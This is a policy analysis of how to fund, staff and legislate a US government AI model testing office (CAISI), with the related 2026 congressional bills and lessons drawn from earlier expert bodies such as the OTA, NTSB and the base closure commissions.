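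The chips would be a small part of the cost. FAS cites an estimate of 128 to 512 processors. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, 512 would cost about $20 million, compared with at least $155 million for the full set-up. The estimate dates from 2025 or earlier and may be too low, because testers now run AI agents repeatedly on long tasks, which takes far more computing than asking a model a list of questions. A larger cluster would still cost little compared with securing it.

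Construction is slow partly because some of the defenses do not exist yet. FAS would start the security research in the first six months but begin building only after a year, which leaves very little time before the office is due to reach full capacity. Mahmood cites commercial projects to suggest that the government could build or convert much larger classified data centers in as little as 18 months. But commercial builders use designs that already work, and they don't have to meet the same standard of security against foreign intelligence services.

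NIST could not easily pay for such a site from its building budget. The President's request would give it $87.8 million in 2027 for construction and repairs across all its facilities. That is little more than half of FAS's lowest set-up estimate, and FAS cites reports that NIST's existing offices are "crumbling".

FAS proposes that CAISI borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories in the interim, building on NIST's existing relationships with them. But a computer approved for classified work does not necessarily meet Level 5, and CAISI would have to compete for time with the laboratories' own projects. A developer might also refuse to send its weights there. For most closed models, CAISI would do better to test on the developer's machines until a secure site is ready, while the laboratories handle tests that involve nuclear secrets.

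In its August report, IFP recommended that CAISI, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies first agree on guidelines for protecting weights, then test them in a government facility. Such a trial makes sense before anyone commits $155 million, since it would show which protections work and how much they slow the testers.

### Taxpayers, developers or donors

Congress could pay for all of this with little effect on the federal budget. IFP compares its $84 million to the price of one F-35 fighter jet. If Congress doesn't act, the Commerce Department could move money within NIST's research account, about 70% of which IFP considers flexible. If the account receives the House's figure of $725 million, raising CAISI from $27 million to $84 million would take about 11% of the flexible part. A cut of that size would noticeably affect NIST's other laboratories, and the next Commerce Secretary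 could reverse the transfer.

The department also has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. The fund could pay for equipment or a short surge of testing, but not for permanent staff. Other agencies may also buy evaluations from CAISI. That would tie its work closely to their needs, but risks that no agency considers its own would get little attention.

The obvious alternative is to charge developers, who create the need for testing and can afford to pay for it. If the five developers with CAISI agreements split the $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million a year, or about 0.3% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in annual sales. Fee revenue could also rise automatically as more companies build frontier models, without a new fight over appropriations.

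Congress would have to approve both the fee and CAISI's right to keep it, because federal agencies must normally send the money they collect to the Treasury. Congress does make exceptions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would let another Commerce agency, the International Trade Administration, keep and use $12 million in fees. IFP has separately suggested fees for some export licenses.

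Fees would work badly under today's voluntary agreements, because a company could avoid paying by withdrawing its models from testing. Even with a legal duty to pay, an office that charged for each test might come to treat developers as customers. Congress could avoid most of that problem by setting a flat charge, unrelated to test results, for every developer above a threshold. CAISI would still lose income if a major developer failed or merged with another, so taxpayers should pay for at least the core staff.

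Donors could pay for some of the rest. The EPIC Act, a bill introduced in two successive Congresses, would create a foundation to raise private money for NIST's work. IFP sees the foundation as a way to fund fellowships and partnerships, but says CAISI would still need appropriations for its main tasks. IFP also wants philanthropists to fund prizes for technology that can verify how companies and countries use AI computing. Prizes and fellowships suit donated money because they can stop without harming the testing program. Donors should not pay the people who judge models, especially since the foundation could accept money from AI companies.

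### The smallest useful team

CAISI could put a dedicated team of about twelve people to work within six months, without a new law or a secure building. The team would test models' hacking abilities, because CAISI already has tasks, earlier scores and access agreements for that. The following staffing plan is a rough estimate based on the 30-day test described earlier.

| Work | People | Likely source |
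|---|---|---|
| Leading the team and briefing officials | 1 | CAISI |
| Getting the model to perform at its best and running the tasks | 4 | CAISI and Tech Force fellows |
| Attacking the safeguards | 3 | Contractors, or specialists on loan from universities and laboratories |
| Writing new tasks and maintaining the software | 2 | Tech Force fellows |
| Statistics | 1 | Another part of NIST |
| Agreements, security and purchasing | 1 | NIST |

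At IFP's average cost, the team would need about $2.7 million for its first six months. That average includes only about $370,000 a year in computing for twelve people, so the office should budget separately for long test runs. The Commerce Department's fund for one-time expenses could cover the first six months, but Congress would have to provide ongoing funding before that money ran out.

The team could test one unreleased closed model at a time through the developer's service, with the filters off, then check the safeguards on the public version. Between those tests, it could examine open-weight models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 in about three weeks. If five developers each released three major models a year and the team completed eight full tests in that time, it would cover about half of the models. Officials would have to choose which to skip, probably starting with models that score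 no better than their predecessors on a quick first test.

A team of twelve could run existing tests of biological safeguards, but would need other agencies' help to interpret an alarming result. It could not hold the weights of closed models, run a biology study with human volunteers, or watch how developers use their models internally. IFP's limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year and add regular tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and for hidden backdoors in foreign models. The President's request would cover that cost and leave $1 million.

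## How are bipartisan proposals drafted before the chance to legislate arrives?

When a crisis makes Congress want to act, it tends to use text that somebody has already written. Two national commissions published draft laws with their reports and got them into the annual defense bill. The bill to write CAISI into law has support in both parties and a unanimous committee vote, but its supporters have not found a larger bill to attach it to. Neither the CAISI bill nor the FRONTIER Act seems to have reached a floor vote by early December 2026, and both expire when this Congress ends on January 3.

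### Why prepare before anyone is listening

The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy, describes three "streams" in policymaking that run mostly independently of one another. People come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists draft and argue over policies, sometimes for years before anyone in power takes an interest. Politics changes through elections, new administrations and shifts in public mood.

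A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to connect the problem, a proposal and political support. It usually closes soon afterward. Officials may decide they have dealt with the problem, another crisis may displace it, or sympathetic people may leave office. A window can also close because nobody has an acceptable proposal ready. Kingdon's account therefore gives advocates a reason to work on the text, which they can control, since they can rarely open a window themselves.

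All three streams moved in 2026. Mythos in April and the Hugging Face break-in in July gave Congress a problem to address. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters in November that AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their vote. Legislators already had drafts, but these did not quite fit the problem. The FRONTIER Act had no rules on containing models during tests, and one of its sponsors had to ask for some after the break-in.

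Kingdon's account is more useful for explaining a success afterward than for predicting one, because an analyst can judge whether the window was open by whether the bill passed. It also doesn't identify which dangers legislators should prepare for.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build the ability to regulate before they choose what to restrict. They make five assumptions: AI that transforms society may arrive within about ten years, its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, nobody yet knows how best to govern it, it will need some governance eventually, and competent institutions take a long time to build. If institutions do take that long, waiting for clear evidence is a poor strategy. Suppose unmistakable evidence of a danger arrived six months before the harm. An office started then, and needing FAS's 18 months to reach full capacity, would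 be ready a year after the harm. Building an office early that proved unnecessary would waste some public money.

Opponents of regulation can object that building government capacity makes regulation more likely. An agency with staff and data will look for uses for them, every worrying test result will become an argument for a new rule, and Congress can widen an existing reporting duty more easily than it can create one. Winter and Bullock say their measures would impose "only negligible burdens on AI companies". That is plausible for hiring testers or protecting whistleblowers, but their list also includes mandatory government testing, which gives the objection some support.

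Britain has had a well-staffed testing institute for three years and still has no binding law on frontier models. The US government, with far less testing capacity, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Two cases aren't proof, but they suggest that a government's willingness to restrict AI depends on things other than its testing capacity, and that a government with good testers has a better chance of restricting the right model. A legislator who still worries that testing will lead to restrictions can vote for a bill that authorizes tests and gives the testing office no power to make rules.

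Safety advocates have the opposite worry, that building options will become an excuse for never using them. Britain's record supports this worry more than the one held by opponents of regulation.

### What makes a proposal ready

A proposal is ready when Congress could pass it, and an agency could start work, without anyone having to settle a basic question first. That takes seven things:

- **Statutory text.** A recommendation to "strengthen evaluation" leaves committee staff to invent the definitions, powers and exceptions in the weeks when they have the least time.
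- **A named host agency.** The choice largely determines which committees consider the bill and who hires the first staff.
- **A cost estimate.** Sponsors who can't defend a number give everyone else a reason to wait.
- **An amendment to existing law, where possible.** The office can then use hiring powers, definitions and confidentiality rules that already work.
- **A plan for the first 180 days.** It should say who acts as director, which staff and agreements carry over, and what the office will test first. A twelve-person team testing models' hacking abilities would be a realistic start for CAISI.
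- **Sponsors in both parties,** preferably on the committees that will handle the bill.
- **A carrier,** meaning a bill that is likely to pass anyway, such as the annual defense bill or a spending bill. Most bills never get time on the floor by themselves.

Detailed text answers more questions but gives opponents more to object to. That can make a proposal harder to attach to a larger bill, because the people managing the bill prefer provisions that nobody will fight over.

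### Two commissions that wrote their own bills

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission through the defense act for fiscal 2019 to find a strategy against cyberattacks. Four of its members were sitting legislators, two of whom chaired it together: Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican. The commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020. According to the U.S. Senate's record of a hearing on the report, many of the proposed reforms were "in legislative format".

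The next defense act alone enacted 25 of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's recommendations, according to The Record's *Cyberspace Solarium update finds much work to be done*. The act created the post of National Cyber Director. President Trump vetoed it over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. A small reform included in a larger bill can therefore become law even when the president objects to other parts of the bill.

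The commission's successor project, CSC 2.0, grades progress every year. The figures below come from the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025), and the counts are calculated from the report's percentages.

| Year | Implemented | Count, of 82 | Nearing implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22.0% | 18 | 13.4% |
| 2022 | 30.5% | 25 | 28.0% |
| 2023 | 40.2% | 33 | 28.0% |
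| 2024 | 47.6% | 39 | 31.7% |
| 2025 | 35.4% | 29 | 34.1% |

These figures can include recommendations that Congress did not enact, because a recommendation counts as implemented if Congress passed it, a president issued an executive order, or somebody took "other definitive action". A single defense act included 25 recommendations, or 30% of the total, which is the closest figure to an enactment rate. Only 18 were graded as implemented in 2021, probably because a recommendation gets a lower grade if a law carries out only part of it.

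People who cite the commission's success often use a higher number. CSC 2.0's *Annual Assessments* gave about 80% for 2024, but that includes recommendations that were only nearing implementation. The 2025 report says that more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, including those from later papers, were implemented or nearing implementation, although its own chart shows 79 of 116, or 68%. The graders have an interest in the commission looking successful, which makes their finding of a sharp decline in 2025 more believable.

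The decline also shows the value of putting an office into law. The Biden administration had revived a center for intelligence on cyber threats, and the Director of National Intelligence announced its closure in August 2025. That same month, the Senate confirmed a new National Cyber Director, whose office was created by the 2021 defense act. A statute protects an office's budget less than its existence. CISA is also established by statute, but the White House still proposed cutting its budget by nearly 17% and its workforce by about a third.

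The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the same 2019 act created, worked in a similar way but did not wait for its final report. In March 2020 it issued early recommendations with a funding table and an appendix of legislative language, in time for that year's defense bill (NSCAI, 2020). Its 2021 *Final Report* also included draft executive orders, so that a president could act on some proposals without Congress.

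Both commissions had help from the people who write the defense bill. Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, led the House subcommittee responsible for cyber and military technology. According to MeriTalk, Stefanik said in March 2021 that "many" of NSCAI's recommendations had gone into the previous year's bill and that many of its final recommendations would go into the next. Langevin served on the Solarium Commission, so he helped write its proposals and then helped decide which of them reached the floor. No one has publicly identified a member of the armed services committees who plays a similar role for CAISI.

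There seems to be no published count of how many NSCAI recommendations became law. Congress did require reports and briefings on what the Defense Department had done about NSCAI's advice and how much it was spending on each activity, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

Some people worry about who drafts these proposals. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired NSCAI. In *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021), Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security praised the commission's "very concrete, strategic plan". Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a former Google employee, called it "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" whose proposals could bring big technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

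Her objection still applies in 2026. Drafting a statute takes lawyers and time, and AI companies have plenty of both. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he will press for legislation in the coming months. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* reports that Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative, replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them.

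Publishing drafts early is the obvious safeguard. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run a group that campaigns on AI policy, argue that Senator Chuck Schumer made a serious mistake in 2023 when he moved much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. The 2026 bills offer some support for their view, because the public draft attracted objections that its sponsors had time to act on. Legislators do still need some privacy to test concessions on one another.

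### How the CAISI bill and the FRONTIER Act separated

Congress first tried to authorize the office in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. In the Senate, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Todd Young sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, which the Commerce Committee approved that July. The House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act in September. Neither bill got a floor vote or was included in that year's defense bill, and both expired in January 2025.

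Neither bill would have overridden state AI laws, so disputes over preemption cannot fully explain why the office still lacks a statute. But preemption soon dominated the debate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were trying again to preempt state laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a framework that would override at least some state laws (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Anyone who proposed preemption after that faced considerable suspicion.

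On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, joined by two more members from each party, published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers of frontier models would accept federal safety plans, audits and fines. In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI.

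The sponsors' explanation could be misread. Trahan's office said in a document that a California law requiring summaries of training data would be preempted, while frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new standards. The draft did not distinguish between the two terms. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override state laws like the one Illinois had just passed. Courts will probably disagree about what the clause does, since reporters and sponsors already do.

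The draft quickly drew objections. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Although three Democrats had put their names to the draft, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

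The draft's breadth made it more vulnerable, because anyone who opposed one part had a reason to oppose the whole. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards as well as frontier models. It would also have renewed a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, whose renewal had stalled partly because some legislators object to CISA.

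Three weeks later, on June 25, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate bill to authorize CAISI. The bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it in NIST. It contained neither the audits nor the preemption proposed in the draft.

The committee reached unanimity partly by leaving things out. Roll Call reported that its Republican chairman, Brian Babin, wanted to authorize CAISI "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", and that Obernolte withdrew his amendments on money and hiring. Democrat Luz Rivas said the majority had threatened to pull a separate bill on data centers, considered the same day, if she offered an amendment. Babin answered that he encouraged debate. A unanimous vote reached this way is evidence that members support CAISI's existence, but weaker evidence that they agree on how large it should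 be.

On July 23, the sponsors introduced the draft's rules on frontier models as a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). They also narrowed the preemption. The bill would still set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. Seven weeks of public criticism had led to a bill with fewer opponents, and several AI safety groups endorsed it.

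Dividing the package had drawbacks, however. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists sections on CAISI and on protecting whistleblowers from retaliation in its contents. The July bill has neither. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, the government would gain emergency powers but no stronger testing office. Passing only the CAISI bill would write the office into law but give companies no new duties.

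Checked against the seven requirements, the two bills look like this:

| Requirement | CAISI bill | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory text | Yes | Yes; Trahan has promised a revision |
| Host agency | NIST | Commerce Department, under a new official |
| Cost | $20 million a year, which its sponsor calls too little | No dedicated sum for the new office |
| Use of existing law | Puts an existing office into statute | Mostly new duties and powers |
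| First 180 days | The office is already running; no detailed plan published | Incident reporting must begin |
| Sponsors | Backing from both parties | Three from each party |
| Carrier | None confirmed | None confirmed |

### A crowded autumn

Congressional committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until the House passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

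On September 16, three Republicans and seven Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, called the summer's incidents "warning shots" in a letter to House leaders. They said that dozens of bipartisan bills had already come out of committee and that the House could take up legislation at once (Rep. Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

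The letter points to floor time as the bottleneck. Leaders decide which bills get it, and a bill that everyone mildly supports can lose out to one that somebody badly wants. Attaching a proposal to a must-pass bill is supposed to solve this problem, and such a bill was available. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

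The defense bill also attracts other AI proposals, though. Senators had tried to use it to pass an antitrust exemption for AI (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). As contested AI provisions accumulate, the bill's managers are more tempted to refuse them all. Getting CAISI into the bill at this stage would depend on the small group of legislators who reconcile the two versions.

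Democrats then won both chambers in the election. On November 19, Trahan summarized her tougher FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline, and 26 House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

Seven members of the bipartisan AI safety caucus are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026). The caucus plans to refine and endorse bills, and to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief legislators soon after an incident. It can't send a bill to the floor, but it could keep bill text up to date between crises, which nobody in the House was clearly responsible for before.

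### Would a new committee help?

Several senators want Congress to reorganize itself first. In September, Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy. Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) released a similar proposal in November, in a letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen replied with a plan for a committee drawn from both chambers. Elissa Slotkin wants to model such a committee on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946.

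A specialized committee could keep its own technical staff and so retain expertise after a crisis fades. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could also send bills to the floor, which joint committees normally cannot do. Without that power, a new committee would add hearings to a Congress whose committees already approve more bills than reach a floor vote.

Existing committee chairs have little reason to give up jurisdiction. The Solarium Commission recommended select committees on cybersecurity in 2020, and five years later Ma and Montgomery found that Congress had shown "no appetite" for consolidating the subject in either chamber. Hickenlooper tries to avoid this fight by describing a committee that would complement the others. But his letter also says the committee would position Democrats "as the party Americans trust", which is unlikely to win over Republicans.

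### What January changes

Sponsors can reintroduce the same text on the new Congress's first day, but committee votes do not carry over, so the unanimous committee vote for the CAISI bill will have no legal effect. Democrats will chair the committees and choose what reaches the floor. Obernolte, who has led on both bills, will be in the minority.

Democrats will still need Republican votes. Hickenlooper wrote that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, which is four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. President Trump can also veto anything that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The bipartisan work of 2026 therefore still matters, though Democrats will bargain from a stronger position and may want more in exchange for giving up state laws than Trahan accepted in June.

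Public opinion gives both parties a reason to negotiate. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. But the question was too broad to show much about people's views on preemption or audits, and a legislator could satisfy most of those who agreed with a fairly weak law.

### Agreement, disagreement and delay

Members of both parties accept that the federal government should be able to test advanced models, and that CAISI should continue. Many in both parties also support requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and let outsiders examine their work. Even Hickenlooper's agenda, which considers a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, begins with third-party evaluation and security risks, where it overlaps with the FRONTIER Act. The remaining disputes concern preemption, funding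 and enforcement, and the consequences of postponing them differ for each.

**Funding** is the safest issue to postpone, because a separate law has to provide the money. It divides the legislators who authorize programs from those who fund them as much as it divides the parties. Postponing it does harm if the bill passes with its $20 million figure unchanged. The next version could avoid this by requiring CAISI to submit a plan with cost estimates before Congress sets a permanent ceiling.

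The CAISI bill can leave preemption of state law for later, but the FRONTIER Act can't. A testing office that imposes no duties on companies has little to do with state law, while a bill that imposes duties has to specify what happens to overlapping state ones, or the courts will decide. Preemption also helps win votes for the rest of the bill. Some Republicans and companies will accept federal audits only in return for a single national standard, and many Democrats will accept that standard only in return for the audits, so removing either would probably lose the votes it was meant to win.

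The bargain could be fairer if Congress displaced each state rule only when the matching federal one takes effect. If Congress instead passed a three-year preemption in July 2027, effective immediately, with federal audits starting a year later, developers would face neither the state rules nor the federal audits for the first year. A federal floor would keep more state rules in force by displacing only the weaker ones, but it would give companies much less of the uniformity they want.

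The three-year limit on preemption would force Congress to return to the subject whether or not there has been a crisis, an advantage its critics tend to overlook. Everyone could prepare for that chance to legislate, but companies would spend the three years lobbying to make the preemption permanent.

Enforcement is the riskiest part to postpone. Once Congress has created a testing office, members may feel they have dealt with AI, which is one of the reasons Kingdon gave for policy windows closing. But insisting on enforcement now could leave CAISI without a statute for another two years, still dependent on the Commerce Secretary for its existence.

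On balance, it is better to pass the CAISI bill separately and keep preemption and enforcement together in the FRONTIER Act. The CAISI bill would cost little, has almost no declared opponents and would make any later law work better. But uncontroversial bills to authorize the office failed to reach the floor in 2024 and seem to have stalled again in 2026, so avoiding disputes is not enough. Supporters also need a larger bill to attach it to and a legislator who will insist on keeping it when negotiators start cutting provisions. If the defense bill passes without it, the next chance could be a spending bill in the spring.

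## Why do some expert bodies study and never act?

Expert bodies fail to change anything mainly because their findings arrive too late, reach people who cannot decide, or reach people who lose nothing by ignoring them. The record of five American bodies suggests that skilled staff don't solve these problems on their own. The Office of Technology Assessment was respected, but nobody had to respond to its findings, and Congress closed it. The base closure commissions, whose recommendations took effect unless Congress stopped them, shut hundreds of military sites.

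### What counts as a failure

An official who rejects expert advice may be right, because the advice may be mistaken or cost more to follow than it is worth. An expert body has failed only if nobody with authority considers its findings in time to use them, or if an official dismisses them without having to explain why.

Being in time depends on more than the study. If the study takes *S* days, the official's decision *R* days and the remedy *F* days, the finding can prevent harm only when

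S + R + F < T,

where *T* is the time left before the harm. Faster testing doesn't help much if *R* has no limit, and Executive Order 14409 sets none.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give legislators technical advice independent of the president's agencies. It had about 200 staff near the end of its existence, and its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995. Committee chairs usually requested studies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to approve each request and reviewed major studies before release. According to OTA's *The OTA Legacy*, a full assessment took one to two years. A Congress lasts two years, so the legislators who requested a study could easily have moved on before it was finished.

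Some of the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) studies did affect decisions. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* describes a review, requested in 1983, that found no scientific basis for using lie detectors to screen employees. Congress restricted employers' use of lie detectors in 1988. A 1994 study of the Social Security Administration's plan to buy new computers gave Congress options that saved several hundred million dollars, probably more than OTA cost in a decade.

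OTA's defenders also valued work that Congress used much later. In the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired OTA's board, recalled that OTA reissued a 1975 report on tanker safety after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. A study of oil tankers can still be useful fifteen years later, but a test of a frontier model may be out of date in six months.

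A new Republican majority stopped funding OTA in 1995 as part of a wider effort to shrink government. Its main argument was that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, as saying that other agencies "do the same thing". Critics also called the office slow and biased. Many Republicans resented its reports on President Reagan's missile defense program, beginning with a 1984 paper that rated the chance of a working defense as too remote to guide policy.

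OTA had tried to avoid such fights by offering options instead of recommendations, unlike the later commissions that drafted their own bills. This won it respect in both parties but few committed supporters. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) cites political scientist Bruce Bimber's finding that OTA had a less formal role in policymaking than Congress's other support agencies. The essay suggests that OTA might have survived if it had been less neutral and gained one party's protection.

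It seems doubtful that taking clearer positions would have protected the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), since its missile defense reports took a clear position and made enemies who later helped close the office. The Congressional Budget Office is a better model. It has angered both parties, but the law calls for its cost estimate when a committee sends a bill to the floor, so legislators have to deal with its work. No step in the legislative process required an OTA study.

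Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. In 2019 the House voted to give the office $6 million, but the final spending act left the money out. OTA has therefore existed in law for three decades without any staff, which suggests that CAISI would need funding as well as authorization.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but cannot write safety rules. It sends recommendations to regulators, companies and others. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Transportation Secretary must answer each one in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department adopts and reasons for anything it refuses. The board publishes the replies. The provision does not require companies to reply, although the board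 asks them to do so within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent (NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*).

The board is often said to get about four-fifths of its recommendations accepted. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. It does not explain the calculation, but the rate varies so little that each year's figure probably covers all recommendations made up to then, which would hide a bad year.

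More recent figures depend heavily on what one counts. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that in 2025 the board closed 67 recommendations after acceptable action and 9 after unacceptable action, a success rate of 88%. That rate excludes recommendations that are still open. The board also counts closures by recipient, so one recommendation sent to five companies can produce five closures.

Regulators' records look worse when journalists count each agency separately. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, examined 1,396 recommendations sent to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 2000. The board had either closed nearly a quarter of them with the FAA's response judged unacceptable or replaced them after another crash. It also considered the FAA's response unacceptable for about a third of the 187 still open, 15 of which were more than ten years old. *Investigative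 report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism center's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on just 5 of 81 recommendations.

Cost explains some of the refusals. The NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would improve safety, while the FAA has to show that an expensive rule is worth its cost. A duty to reply makes such disagreements visible but doesn't settle them. In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on aircraft used for charter and similar services, and it has repeated the request five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people.

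The response to the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people, shows that recommendations take effect faster when one official can act on them. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations to the Transportation Secretary that March, long before it finished investigating, and he acted on them immediately, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The final report, in January 2026, made 50 recommendations, many of which need new rules, equipment or legislation. Six months later the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the gaps (WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026)).

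Investigators also get changes made without issuing a formal recommendation. After a train hit the end of a track in Pennsylvania, the operator worked with them to cut the speed limit for trains approaching terminal stations from 15 to 5 miles an hour. As with the British AI testers, an informal request was enough when the fix was easy.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the Energy Secretary on the safety of sites that make and handle nuclear weapons material. It has no power to shut them, but it has more ways than the NTSB to make an official respond. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a recommendation normally goes through these steps:

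1. The board sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It publishes the final recommendation. The Secretary then has 45 days to accept or reject it publicly.
3. If the Secretary rejects any part, the board must reaffirm or revise its advice. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to Congress.
4. For anything accepted, the Secretary has 90 days to produce a plan and a year to complete it, or must explain the delay to Congress.

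The second round is particularly useful because a Secretary who wants to reject the advice has to do so again after reading the board's answer, with several congressional committees watching. The Secretary can still refuse, or report that the work is impracticable for budget reasons.

The process is far too slow for AI. Even if the Secretary accepts a recommendation at once and nobody asks for an extension, the time limits add up to about 530 days. For an "imminent or severe threat", the board skips most of these steps and sends its recommendation to the president, who must decide personally, but the law sets no deadline for that decision.

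The board also has good legal means of getting information. Without waiting for a request, it must investigate any event or practice at these sites that it thinks may harm the public (U.S. Code). In 2019 Congress strengthened its right to "prompt and unfettered access". If the Secretary refuses a written request for information, both sides must report the refusal to Congress. An AI testing office could use the same rule when a company or another agency withholds a model.

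Vacancies can stop the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board from acting. Three members must take part for it to do formal business, according to its compilation of its governing law (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2016). A president can therefore block new recommendations by leaving seats empty, without any change in the law, although members may stay on until their successors arrive.

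### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to investigate industrial accidents, but the board did not begin work until 1998. It has usually had only a few dozen staff. From May 2020 until early 2022, the five-seat board had only one member, and its backlog of unfinished investigations grew. It published the last volumes of its report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2016.

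The law gives the Environmental Protection Agency and the Labor Department 180 days to answer the board's recommendations, with reasons for any refusal. This resembles the NTSB's arrangement, but the deadline begins only when the board makes a recommendation, and a board without enough investigators can take years to make one.

Even a timely warning may not lead to a rule. In 2006 the board recommended a national workplace standard on combustible dust. In 2008 a dust explosion at a Georgia sugar refinery killed 14 people. The Labor Department's safety agency started work on a standard the next year, then dropped it in 2017. The law did not require the agency to finish a rule it had started.

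### The base closure commissions

Closing a military base saves each taxpayer a little and costs one district a lot, so that district's representatives fight hard and few others care. For about a decade after Congress tightened the rules on closures in 1977, the Defense Department closed almost no major domestic bases. Congress ended the deadlock by letting closures go ahead unless it voted to block them.

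Under a 1990 law, the Defense Department proposed a list of military bases to close, and an independent commission held hearings and revised it. The president had about two weeks to accept or reject the whole list. If the president accepted it, Congress could not amend the list to save individual bases, and the closures went ahead unless it passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days. The president could veto that resolution, so opponents would probably have needed two-thirds of both chambers.

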